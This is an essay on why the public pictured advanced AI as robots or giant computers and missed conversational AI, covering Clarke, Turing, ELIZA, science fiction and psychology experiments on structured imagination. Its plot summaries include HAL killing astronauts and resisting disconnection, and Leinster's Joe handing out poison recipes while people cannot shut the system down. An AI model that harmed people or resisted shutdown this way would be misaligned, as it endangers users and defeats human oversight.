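# Why people imagined advanced AI poorly: robots, talking computers and the missed lesson of Siri

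## What people expected of intelligent machines and what arrived

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people need intelligence for, such as understanding a sentence, recognising a face or planning a journey. Storytellers described artificial servants long before computers existed, and by the middle of the twentieth century novels, films and magazines had given the public a few stock images, such as the metal man and the giant electronic brain. Many people knew advanced AI only through these images, while others knew the term but had no definite idea of what it would look like or do.

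The first AI that large numbers of ordinary people used for almost any purpose was a text box on a screen. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers messages on nearly every subject. According to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*, it had a hundred million users within two months and, by OpenAI's count, nine hundred million a week by February 2026. *What Was AI?* also observes that people who say "artificial intelligence" now usually mean the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

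ChatGPT took many people by surprise, although few inventions had been anticipated for so long and millions had been talking to Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, since 2011. Café Américain's *Living in the Future* describes ChatGPT as "let loose on an unprepared world" and adds that its conversation gave many people the impression that true AI had come out of science fiction. These reactions are hard to reconcile, because people should have been prepared for something they knew from films.

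Writers had certainly foreseen talking machines. HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), converses fluently. But HAL is a single, presumably very expensive machine that runs a spacecraft, and the astronauts talk with it because they are on board. People rarely pictured talk as a cheap, everyday way to get a capable machine to do all sorts of work, with a pupil asking her phone about fractions and her father asking the same program to soften an email to the landlord.

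These details matter because people would have acted on them, although any prediction can be made to fail by requiring enough detail. An education ministry that expected HAL would have had nothing to prepare, but one that expected every pupil to have a free essay-writer on their phone would have had a great deal to do.

### Clarke's two lists

Before working on the screenplay of *2001*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published a chart in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that sorted inventions and discoveries into the Expected and the Unexpected. (Kirkus Reviews lists the book under June 1962, though later writers often date the chart to 1963.) Snarkmarket's *Perplexing DaVinci* (2007) lists automobiles, flying machines and telephones on the expected side, and sound recording, relativity and atomic clocks on the unexpected side. The expected side also included robots, along with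 immortality, invisibility and levitation, so being expected was little indication that an invention was on its way.

Clarke explained the division with a thought experiment. If Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin were shown a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter, all four would understand how it worked once they had got over the workmanship. But they would be lost if shown a television set, a nuclear reactor, a radar installation or an electronic computer, because they lacked the ideas needed to explain it. Even a simple device could be baffling. The early atomic bomb, as Clarke described it, amounted to banging two lumps of metal together, but no scientist of 1890 would have believed in it.

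The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who discussed the chart on his blog The Technium, called this the "perplex the ancient" test. He also pointed out, in *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, that Clarke seems to have had no data, since he had not searched old books for the first mention of each device. The lists are one well-read man's judgement and weak historical evidence, but they are still useful for where they place robots and computers. Clarke put robots with the things people had long expected and the electronic computer, the only thing that could plausibly run a robot, with the things that would have baffled Leonardo, which means people had expected robots without any notion of what would control them.

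This fits Kelly's guess that an "expected" invention needs a good analogy to a familiar activity or fantasy that people can already picture, a point he credits to the computer designer Danny Hillis. A robot passes this test easily because it resembles a person made of metal. Radar and quantum computers do badly because they work by forces nobody can see. ChatGPT passes only in part. Franklin would have grasped at once the idea of a correspondent who replies to any letter on any subject, but he would not have understood the mechanism, in which billions of numbers are adjusted until a program predicts text well. That mechanism has no visible form, so he could not have drawn it.

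Kelly returned to the chart in a later essay, *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*. He calls AI "Over-Expected", the most widely and thoroughly anticipated invention of all, but says the public has only one picture of it, and a bad one. When people imagine a smart robot, he says, they think of the Terminator, the killing machine of the 1984 film. He uses this to explain why people fear AI and to argue against regulating it early. That conclusion is open to doubt, and the premise is too strong, since R2-D2 is also a smart robot and nobody fears it. Still, a century of stories about AI had made the arrival of thinking machines seem likely to many people, while giving them only a handful of images of what would arrive.

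Kelly contrasts AI with the internet, which he says science fiction missed. His argument is weaker here, because in his earlier essay he counted the World Wide Web as expected, as the long-sought "universal library and answer machine". Clarke also wrote about the coming revolution in communications in a 1962 essay. American Heritage, which later reprinted it as *Foreseeing the Future*, credits him with foreseeing electronic mail, working from home and the internet. Whether the internet was expected depends on how it is described. Several people foresaw a library that could be reached from home, but hardly anyone foresaw a web of linked pages that anybody could add to. The same is true of intelligent machines, and most disagreements over whether somebody "predicted" ChatGPT arise because the two sides have different descriptions in mind.

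### Form, ability and date

A forecast about intelligent machines can cover what form they will take, what they will be able to do, and when they will arrive. People tend to treat these as one question, but a forecaster can do well on one and get the others wrong.

Arthur C. Clarke wrote in a 1970 magazine article, *The Future Isn't What It Used to Be*, that "ultra-intelligent machines" would probably exist by 2001. A timetable he drew up in 1958 had AI beginning by the late 1990s, according to The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*. His 2001 list, which Ray Kurzweil reproduced in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, put human-level AI at 2020.

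The 1970 article was fairly accurate about what computers would be able to do. Clarke expected a home computer that would run the household, teach the children, answer the telephone and do the income tax returns. Chatbots now help with homework and tax forms every day.

Clarke imagined this machine as a "central brain" installed somewhere in the house, like the furnace or the air conditioning, with small robots that would run about cleaning and doing odd jobs. Elsewhere in the same article he described a console with a screen, a camera, a keyboard and a microphone, which he expected within ten years. Anyone could use it to exchange words and pictures with anyone else, and it would eventually connect to a global electronic library, where users would dial a number of 20 or 30 digits to get a book. Clarke had described both a machine clever enough to teach a child and the terminal at which the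 child would sit, but he did not combine them, and he did not suggest that someone might simply ask the library a question.

About the ultra-intelligent machine itself he offered no picture at all. Once it came, he wrote, "all bets are off".

The main question is why people wrongly imagined the form AI would take. When they expected it to arrive matters little. Someone who in 1990 expected a talking helper on every desk by 2060 had the form right, even though the date was a few decades too late. Ability matters only where it determines form. If a machine can recognise only a few dozen requests, people will use it as a remote control, however pleasant its voice. If it can handle any sentence they give it, they can use it as a tutor or a clerk, and talking becomes the natural way to use it.

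### Voice assistants, chatbots and language models

That difference in ability separates two kinds of product that look much alike. A voice assistant, such as Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is a spoken interface to a phone, loudspeaker or other device. In rough outline, voice assistants before the 2020s listened for a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri", turned the words after it into text, matched the text to one of a limited set of commands, and carried out that command, such as starting a timer, reporting the weather or calling a number. Engineers had to provide for each kind of request in advance, so although users heard a voice, they were in effect choosing from a menu they could not see.

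A large language model has no preset menu of tasks. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. To answer, it picks a likely next fragment of a word, adds it to the text so far and repeats the step. Many tasks can take the form of a text to continue. A question can be followed by its answer, a French paragraph by its English translation, and a description of a program by the code. One model can therefore do thousands of things that nobody listed beforehand.

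"Chatbot", the loosest of these words, means any program that exchanges messages with a person, however it works. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, was a chatbot that looked for patterns in what the user typed and sent back scripted phrases. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model. Companies have since put language models behind their voice assistants too, so one can no longer tell from a brand name such as Alexa which kind of program is answering. The more useful term is "conversational AI", meaning a system that can hold an open-ended exchange in ordinary language, typed or spoken. ChatGPT fits this definition, but the Siri of 2011 did not, even though it could speak.

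Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving taxi. National Geographic reports that researchers often contrast babies, who learn by interacting with the world around them, with AI systems, which learn passively from huge amounts of information that people feed them. In popular depictions of AI, a robot that could discuss philosophy could generally also carry the tea. But AI that was fluent in language reached the public well before a household robot that could carry the tea. In an August 2026 post on The Technium, Kelly still described the cleverest AIs as "masters of words" that had yet to acquire spatial intelligence.

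### Three ways of missing it

People failed to picture conversational AI in different ways. Some had only a blank expectation. A commuter in 2019, for example, might read that AI will transform the economy and think this is probably true, but if asked what she will see of it at her own desk, she can say only "computers, I suppose". She has no mistaken image to correct, and ChatGPT surprises her much as any new gadget might.

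Her neighbour, asked the same thing, draws a silver humanoid with glowing eyes. His stock picture does more harm than her blank because it feels like knowledge. Such pictures are slow to fade. In October 2026, when chatbots were everywhere, Kelly wrote that most people's idea of AI fifty years on was "one huge AI in the sky". Fiction writers have had trouble too. The essay *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) looks mainly at short stories from the preceding decade. It finds that AI is common in them but that the genre has been "curiously slow, even reluctant" to reflect machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from data and underlies nearly all current AI.

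Underwood (2021), in *Why SF hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning*, made much the same complaint almost two years before ChatGPT, so hindsight explains at most part of it. He expected models to matter less for being "intelligent" than for letting people explore a space of possible stories or proteins together, and he thought the result could be weirder than either science fiction or journalism had taught readers to expect. Novelists are probably not to blame. Liu (2026), in *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, counts the genre's inability to predict as a good thing. Novelists have good reason to give a machine villain a body or a glowing eye, but readers go wrong when they treat that villain as a forecast.

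The remaining failure is that people don't see the voice assistants they already use as early versions of more capable AI. A man may have asked his phone to time his eggs every morning for years, and found it handy, without ever thinking of it as a crude forerunner of a machine that could plan his meals for the week and explain why the eggs went grey. He may also picture AI as a silver humanoid, but he doesn't connect that image with his phone. A survey that asks people to draw AI will record the humanoid but won't show how they think about the phone.

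Clarke told a similar story in 1970. When news of the telephone reached Britain, the chief engineer of the post office replied that the Americans might need it but the British had plenty of messenger boys. He knew what the device did but saw it only as a substitute for the messengers. The comparison is a little unfair to the man with the eggs, because the engineer had a real telephone to judge, which already did, badly and over short distances, what later telephones would do well. The phone in the kitchen was matching a sentence to a command, and improving its list of commands would never have turned it into a language model. It resembled later AI in form but lacked the ability, so it is debatable how much anyone should have learned from it.

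## Robots, giant computers and HAL: the pictures fiction had supplied by 1968

When *2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968, its audience already knew several kinds of intelligent machine from fiction: the humanoid servant that might turn on its owner, the computer as big as a house, and the machine that replied when someone spoke to it. People kept drawing on these stock pictures for the next fifty years. Each leaves out something that users of ChatGPT now take for granted.

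### Servants and rebels

The oldest known story of anything like AI is in the *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. In the poem, Hephaestus, the god of smiths, has forged golden attendants who look like living girls. They have intelligence, speech and strength, and they do the work of human servants. Another legend credits Hephaestus with a dangerous machine, Talos, a bronze giant who patrols the shores of Crete and throws stones at pirates.

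From the late seventeenth century to the early nineteenth, European craftsmen built clockwork figures such as Jacques de Vaucanson's flute player, which had no intelligence but made an artificial person seem possible. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), the student Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, and goes mad. Olimpia says almost nothing except "Ah, ah!", but Nathanael thinks nobody has ever understood him so well. Two years later, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* supplied the plot in which the creature turns on its maker.

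The Czech playwright Karel Čapek combined the servant and the rebel in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers and ships them everywhere. They are made of a synthetic living substance and look so much like people that a visitor takes the manager's robot typist for a young woman, and then takes the human directors for robots. By the end the robots have killed every human being but one. The image of robots as metal men came from films such as *Metropolis* (1927) and from showmen. At the New York World's Fair of 1939, Westinghouse exhibited Elektro, a seven-foot metal man that walked, smoked cigarettes and spoke a few hundred words from gramophone records.

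Isaac Asimov, who was tired of stories about robots that destroyed their makers, set out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on the Cambridge project, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that the laws are a storytelling device, since there would be no story if they worked. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that after "Runaround" he never stopped thinking about how minds might work.

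The robot in these stories has hands, works in someone's house or factory, and either obeys its master or kills him. It can usually talk, but talking is a small part of its job. Nothing about this robot suggests that one program might hold ten million conversations at once.

### The giant brain

The image of the enormous computer came from the newspapers. In February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, an electronic calculator with some 18,000 vacuum tubes that filled a large room and worked out the paths of artillery shells. The press called it a giant brain. Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician who had used ENIAC, complained about the phrase "electronic brain" in a letter to *The Times* that autumn, but this had little effect. Edmund Berkeley titled his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. On election night in 1952 the American network CBS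 had a UNIVAC computer forecast the result from early returns. It projected a landslide for Eisenhower. The network thought this so unlikely that it held the forecast back, and viewers learned afterwards that the machine had been right.

In 1950 it was accurate to picture a computer as a room full of cabinets. The mistake was to suppose that a cleverer computer would need a bigger room. In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), two technicians tend miles of machinery called Multivac. One night, drunk, they ask it how to reverse the running-down of the universe, and it replies that it lacks the data. Asimov did foresee that computers would shrink. In a later scene, a family travels with a small descendant of Multivac aboard their ship, and when the children worry about the stars going out, their father asks it the question to calm them. A parent might use a chatbot in much the same way today,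 but readers tend to remember Multivac's miles of relays and the question about the universe.

The Hollywood comedy *Desk Set* (1957) came closer still. An engineer installs a computer in the reference library of a television network, where Katharine Hepburn and her colleagues answer telephone questions on anything from baseball to poetry. The librarians expect the computer to take their jobs. An operator types in the questions, and the machine prints the answers, some of them absurd.

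People who imagined AI as a giant brain did not give it a robot's body, and they understood that a machine could be useful just by answering questions. But they did not imagine ordinary people using it. In their stories, a government or a corporation owned the machine, and experts asked it questions important enough to justify the expense.

### Machines that answer back

According to medieval rumour, the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste had made a bronze head that could answer any question. The Royal Society calls it "a proto-Siri, perhaps", and notes that such stories end with the oracle destroyed, sometimes by a terrified layman, as a warning against claiming divine powers. In Robert Greene's Elizabethan comedy *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, the friar falls asleep after years of work, leaving his servant on watch. The head says "Time is", then "Time was", but the servant thinks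 neither remark is worth waking his master for. The head then says "Time is past" and breaks.

In *Star Trek*, which began on American television in September 1966, Captain Kirk and his officers routinely question the ship's computer aloud, and a flat female voice reads out a record or a calculation. This routine use makes it the closest to later AI of the machines that a mass audience knew by 1968. But the crew mostly ask it for facts and calculations, and do the explaining, advising and writing themselves. Viewers also had no reason to think that they would ever have such a computer of their own.

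HAL, in *2001*, is a far better talker. He runs the ship taking five men to Jupiter, plays chess with one of them, asks to see another's sketches and gives an interview to the BBC. Then he reports a fault in an antenna unit, and an identical computer on Earth concludes he is mistaken. Two of the astronauts shut themselves in a pod where he cannot hear them and agree to disconnect him if he is wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. He kills one of them and the three in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece, while HAL pleads, grows childish and finally sings "Daisy Bell".

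The critic Bob Mondello, in Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), says that HAL shocked audiences because earlier film robots had been "about brawn, not brain" and had generally followed orders. This is one critic's account of how audiences felt, and it simplifies a little, since the computer in *Desk Set* was all brain. But HAL did change what talking machines meant to people. The film presents him as good company over a chessboard, with a calm voice that Mondello compares with Siri's, yet his best-known line is his polite refusal to open the pod bay door.

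### Why machines had bodies

The Royal Society's report offers three reasons why storytellers have so often given intelligent machines a human shape. People, at least in the West, think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings as human, including gods, angels and demons. They have imagined machines doing human work, so they picture a metal version of the worker. And film and television need bodies on the screen, and human actors are the easiest way to supply them. These ideas came from four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 participants. Nobody at the workshops tested them, but a reader can roughly check them against the stories.

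The claim that humans are the model of intelligence does well with Homer and badly with the 1950s. If it were the main reason, the cleverest machines ought to look the most human. Multivac and HAL are cabinets and lenses, while plenty of humanoid robots are dim. A research summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, which sorts the AI of science fiction into four types, also complicates matters. Two of them, an aid to human tasks and a manager of facilities, have little human appearance. The type that looks most human also has strong language skills, so a reader of such stories would have learned to expect good conversation from something with a face. (Psychologists have since studied in experiments how far people's imagined creatures copy the ones they know.)

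The human work that imagined robots do explains their arms better than their faces. Hephaestus's attendants need arms to support their master. But C-3PO, the golden robot of *Star Wars* (1977), is a translator and diplomat, and the Royal Society cites him as an example of a machine in the shape of the person it replaces. He doesn't need legs to translate; the filmmakers gave him a body so that he could act in scenes.

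There is better evidence for the explanation that drama on screen needs bodies. If that is right, bodiless AI should appear more often in print than on film, and the Royal Society's examples of it, by E.M. Forster, Robert Heinlein and Iain M. Banks, are all prose. Kubrick solved the problem by giving HAL a red lens and a good actor's voice. Mondello adds that Hollywood missed what AI now does, such as making undergraduate writing courses unteachable, because none of it is very cinematic. But the needs of the screen cannot explain why Homer, whose audience had only words, also imagined machines with bodies, so no single reason covers the whole history.

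The dramatic reason for making a machine humanlike mostly disappears when the machine is only a voice, although the film *Her* later managed a love story with one. The link to human work remains in the job title. The voice is a secretary or a tutor, and people expect from it what they would expect from a person in that job. The habit of using humans as the model persists most strongly. Listeners give a voice a sex, a mood and a character without being asked, and Mondello, writing about HAL, wavers between "he" and "it".

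Most of this history concerns stories in English, and XR Stories' *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes the research on portrayals in other languages as sparse. The best-known contrast is with Japan, where, the Royal Society reports, fiction also usually gives AI a body but presents it more often as a friend or a tool than as a slave. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin 28, from a 1956 comic, is a giant robot with no will of its own that people steer by remote control. British newspapers tend to invoke the Terminator, while the Japanese are more likely to think of Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat who first appeared at the end of the 1960s. Fear of AI therefore seems to vary between cultures more than the assumption that it will have a body, so a Japanese child of 1965 might have looked forward to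 AI more than an English child but been just as surprised to find it in a text box.

### Turing's teleprinter

The British mathematician Alan Turing had deliberately left the machine's body out of consideration. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another tries to work out from their answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. The answers should be typed, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by their voices. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

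He wrote that the arrangement draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions. He thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. This is very close to a definition of conversational AI, seventy-two years before ChatGPT.

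Turing's sample questions look much like things people now type into chatbots. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The replies are less like a chatbot's. The player declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. After about thirty seconds it gives the sum as 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. The error is presumably deliberate, since Turing says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose. A machine succeeds in the game by being as limited as a person. Turing had the typed exchange and the breadth of subject, but he was designing a test, and someone who reads about a test will picture an examiner trying to catch the machine out. It takes a further step to picture someone using the machine because they need a sonnet.

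Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. These computers would have a storage capacity of a thousand million binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine he was using. He also wanted the rules to allow machines whose builders had used largely experimental methods and could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked. That description fits few of the period's fictional machines, though it fits large language models rather well.

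Other researchers built machines with bodies that looked nothing like a human's. The Royal Society mentions Elmer and Elsie, the robot tortoises that William Grey Walter built in 1948. But robot tortoises and teleprinters were not striking enough to advertise a film.

### ELIZA

The first well-known program that people could converse with did very little. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a system in which the user sat at an electric typewriter connected to a distant IBM computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Several people could use the computer at once, and each had the impression of being its only user. The user typed a sentence and pressed the return key twice, and the program typed a reply.

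ELIZA used a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. The program read each sentence from left to right, looking up every word in the list and swapping first and second person, so that "my" became "your" and "you" became "I". It kept only one phrase or clause. If it found several keywords, it generally used the highest-ranked one. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". He ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have someone in mind, so the program could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

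Next ELIZA tried to fit the sentence to each of the keyword's templates in turn. Suppose the user typed "You are very helpful". After ELIZA exchanged the persons, this became "I are very helpful", which the user never saw. The first template under "you" required the words "I remind you of", so it did not match. The second template required "I are" with anything before or after, so it matched and left "very helpful" as a separate piece. A reassembly rule then put a stock phrase, "What makes you think I am", in front of that piece, and ELIZA typed "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time that template matched, ELIZA used another stock phrase to avoid repeating itself too soon.

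If ELIZA found no keyword, it could fall back on a remark such as "Please go on" or return to something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the most important word in a sentence, the program stored a reworked copy for later. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, a young woman says near the beginning that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the word "Bullies", for which ELIZA has no rule, and it asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. ELIZA produced what reads like a therapist's insight by adding a new opening to her stored sentence. The largest dictionary anyone had tried held about fifty keywords, and Software Heritage's *ELIZA* puts the whole program at 411 lines of code.

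Weizenbaum chose the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with knowing nothing. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has some purpose and supplies the understanding himself, much as Nathanael did for Olimpia.

Weizenbaum wrote that it was very hard to convince some subjects that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, people still felt a sense of intimacy with the program after he explained that it understood nothing. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

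These stories have long been repeated on thin evidence. They come largely from Weizenbaum, who gave no figures. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) could not identify the secretary, but found that he had tidied the famous conversation before publishing it. In a March 1965 version, the young woman hopes to get along with her father; in the published version, it is her mother. The anecdotes do show that a few lines of text with no face or voice could draw some people in, but nobody recorded how many people or for how long.

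*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to be a platform for studying how people read meaning into what machines say, not a companion. It cites the title of his 1966 paper, the experiments he proposed there and an unpublished outline in his hand. Weizenbaum never ran those experiments, so the argument rests on what he planned. But it fits what he wrote in 1966 about improving the program. He wanted a version that would admit what it had failed to understand, and he hoped that by talking with many people and learning from each it would become an "interesting and even useful conversational partner". His description was a better forecast of the modern chatbot than any film of the decade.

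Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who have worked on the surviving papers, add that the therapist was only one of several scripts. Another taught arithmetic, and teachers at MIT and Harvard used later versions of the program in education, so by the end of the 1960s a handful of students had worked with a typed machine tutor. The public, however, heard about the therapist. Newspapers and magazines, including *Playboy*, covered ELIZA, according to The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*. Later programmers copied the therapist script and mistook it for the whole system. The original code was missing until researchers found it in MIT's archives in 2021, and *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got it running again on an emulator. In the 1960s there was no word for such a program, since "chatbot", as Shrager notes, dates from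 the 1990s.

### Stories that came close

Several writers had already imagined large parts of what came later. In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells and press buttons to get food, play music and call one another. Vashti lectures on music to an audience she never meets and speaks to her son, on the far side of the world, through a glowing plate. People come to worship the Machine, forget how to repair it, and die when it fails. The Royal Society counts the Machine as a distributed AI. The story depicts video calls and dependence on technology well, but Vashti hardly ever talks to the Machine itself, using it mainly to talk to other people.

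Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) came much closer to modern AI. Every home has a "logic", a set with a screen and keys, connected to a central store of information that supplies news, telephone service and answers to questions. One of them, Joe, leaves the factory with a tiny defect and begins to improve the service for everybody. Screens all over town invite people to ask how to do anything. A man who asks how to get rid of his wife receives a recipe for poison, others learn how to rob banks, and children get past the filters. The repairman who tells the story cannot have the system shut down, because business and government run on it. He finds Joe in a family's house, unplugs him and hides him in the cellar. Leinster anticipated ordinary households typing questions on any subject, and even the safety problem. Joe does not chat much, but no other story of its time describes so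 well how people would use AI.

Roald Dahl and Stanisław Lem imagined machines that write. In Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), an engineer and failed author named Adolph Knipe reasons that grammar follows nearly mathematical rules. He builds a machine that writes magazine stories, then novels, with controls for theme and style and pedals for the amount of passion. He and his employer then pay authors to stop writing and lend their names to the machine's work. Dahl foresaw that machines would produce cheap prose in bulk, and what this might do to writers. But in his story one firm owns the machine, and readers do not know it exists.

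In Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), the inventor Trurl feeds tons of poetry to his electronic bard, a machine that writes poems on request. His rival Klapaucius tries to defeat it by demanding a tragic poem about a haircut, six lines long, with every word beginning with the same letter. The machine produces one at once. He then asks for a love poem in the language of mathematics, and it writes that as well. Many people tested ChatGPT with similar requests in its first weeks. Lem wrote the book in Polish, and it did not appear in English until 1974.

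In Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), Mike, the computer that manages the Moon for its colonial government, has become conscious without anyone intending it. Only Mannie, a repairman, notices, after Mike issues a janitor a pay cheque for trillions of dollars as a joke. They talk over the ordinary telephone, and Mannie goes through lists of jokes to teach him which ones are funny. Mike can be a man or a woman, invents a politician whom he plays on the telephone and on video, and helps to run a revolution. He talks at least as well as HAL and is a much better friend. But he is a single mainframe, and only a few conspirators ever know that they are talking to a computer.

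Print's smaller audience cannot fully explain why none of these became a stock picture of AI, because the BBC put "The Machine Stops" on television in 1966. There was also little for an illustrator to draw, since a logic looks like a television set and Mike sounds like a man on the telephone. HAL was hardly more than a red light, however, and he became as famous as any robot after millions saw a film in which he murdered one astronaut and locked another out of the ship. The Royal Society observes that stories favour conflict, and quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve films on the strength of earlier films. Newspapers in a hurry likewise reuse familiar pictures of AI, so an image that became popular early could stay popular for decades, whether or not it was a good forecast. Leinster's story appeared more than twenty years before HAL, but it was a comic tale in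 a science fiction magazine, and no film studio had publicised Joe.

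## Experiments on how people imagine things that do not yet exist, 1994 to 2007

Most people in 1994 could have named a robot or a talking computer from a film, but that does not explain why they would fall back on one when picturing a machine nobody had built. Thomas Ward, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, spent much of the 1990s studying how freely people imagine things. He asked students to draw animals from other planets. Although no answer could be wrong, most of their animals had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides.

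Ward used the term "structured imagination" for the way newly imagined things inherit the features of known ones. He and his colleagues admitted that this is partly a truism, because people can only build new ideas from what they already know. They wanted to know which parts of that knowledge people use, and whether people can stop using them when they try.

### The path of least resistance

Ward's explanation was the path-of-least-resistance model. Suppose an experimenter asks a student to imagine an animal on a distant planet. The student could think about animals in general and work out what any living thing would need there, such as a source of energy and a way of finding it. But it is much easier to start from a known example of the category, which psychologists call an exemplar. She takes whichever animal comes to mind most readily, perhaps a dog, and gives the new creature its head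 at the front, two eyes and a leg at each corner. She then alters a few features to suit the task, adding two legs and colouring the fur blue, so the creature looks strange but still has the layout of a dog.

Ward presented this as a common strategy that people can avoid. In his group's later experiments, about a third of the students gave no sign of starting from a particular example, and judges rated those students' inventions as more original.

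Ward published his first full set of experiments in 1994. Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999), in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, recall that the creatures students designed "uniformly" had bilateral symmetry, sense organs and limbs. In his own summary, quoted in *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, Ward says this only of the majority of creatures. The tendency persisted when he told students to use their wildest imagination. They relied more on birds when he told them the creature had feathers, and more on fish when he mentioned scales. Ward also examined creatures that science fiction writers had invented and found much the same structure in them.

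The result has also appeared outside Texas. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, gave a similar task to students in an English writing class at a Japanese university. Of the 25 who completed it, 88 per cent gave their creature eyes and 72 per cent gave it legs. A few chose an unlikely body, such as a balloon or a chocolate bar, and then added familiar parts, giving the chocolate bar eyes, arms and legs.

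The students were not necessarily wrong to give aliens eyes and legs, since eyes are useful wherever there is light and legs wherever there is ground. The experiments measure how closely an imagined thing resembles known things, and nobody can check the drawings against a real alien. AI, however, eventually arrived, so people can compare it with what they had imagined.

### Trying to be original

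In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) tested whether students would imagine stranger aliens if they tried harder. The study had 105 students in three groups. One group was asked simply to invent an alien animal, and another to make it as wildly different from Earth animals as they could. Both groups were equally likely to produce symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs. The second group introduced more variations, but mainly in the number of eyes or legs.

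Ward and Sifonis asked the remaining group to imagine things that might live on another planet, without limiting the students to animals or asking for a drawing at the start. More of these students left out the standard senses and limbs, although 75 per cent still included them. Removing the limit to animals did more to move students away from familiar animal features than urging them to be different. The wording of a question about future machines may matter in the same way, since the word "robot" almost always leads people to imagine a body, and "computer" a box.

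In Ward's early results, students who said they had started from an Earth animal drew less original creatures, but starting from the animal may not have been the cause. Perhaps less creative people are just more likely to start that way. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, had tested whether seeing examples makes people's drawings resemble those examples. Of their 94 students, some spent 90 seconds looking at three sketches of invented creatures, each with four legs, two antennae and a tail, while others sat quietly for the same time. All then had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could.

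Students in both groups drew about three creatures each. Those who had seen the sketches put tails on 37 per cent of their creatures, while the others put them on 15 per cent. For antennae the figures were 17 and 5 per cent, and for four legs 19 and 14 per cent. The students also invented toys. After seeing three examples that all used a ball, they put a ball in 31 per cent of their designs, compared with 11 per cent without examples. In a further experiment, a 23-minute task between the examples and the drawing did not significantly weaken the effect. In another, Smith and his colleagues told students to make their ideas very different from the examples, and this did not weaken it either.

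People may copy examples even when they know which features to avoid. Marsh and colleagues taught students invented words for familiar things. The words for fruit, for example, all had one syllable and three letters and ended in D. The students then made up words for more items in each category, under firm instructions not to copy any aspect of the examples. Across four experiments with 332 people, their words still tended to follow the patterns, although they could list the features they were supposed to avoid.

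Marsh had found something similar in an earlier study of groups who suggested ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, he and his colleagues asked each member for ideas that nobody had suggested the first time. About 20 per cent of the "new" ideas were repeats. The same people mistook old ideas for new ones far less often when they looked through a list and said where each idea had come from. They had the information to avoid repeats, but did not use it while coming up with ideas.

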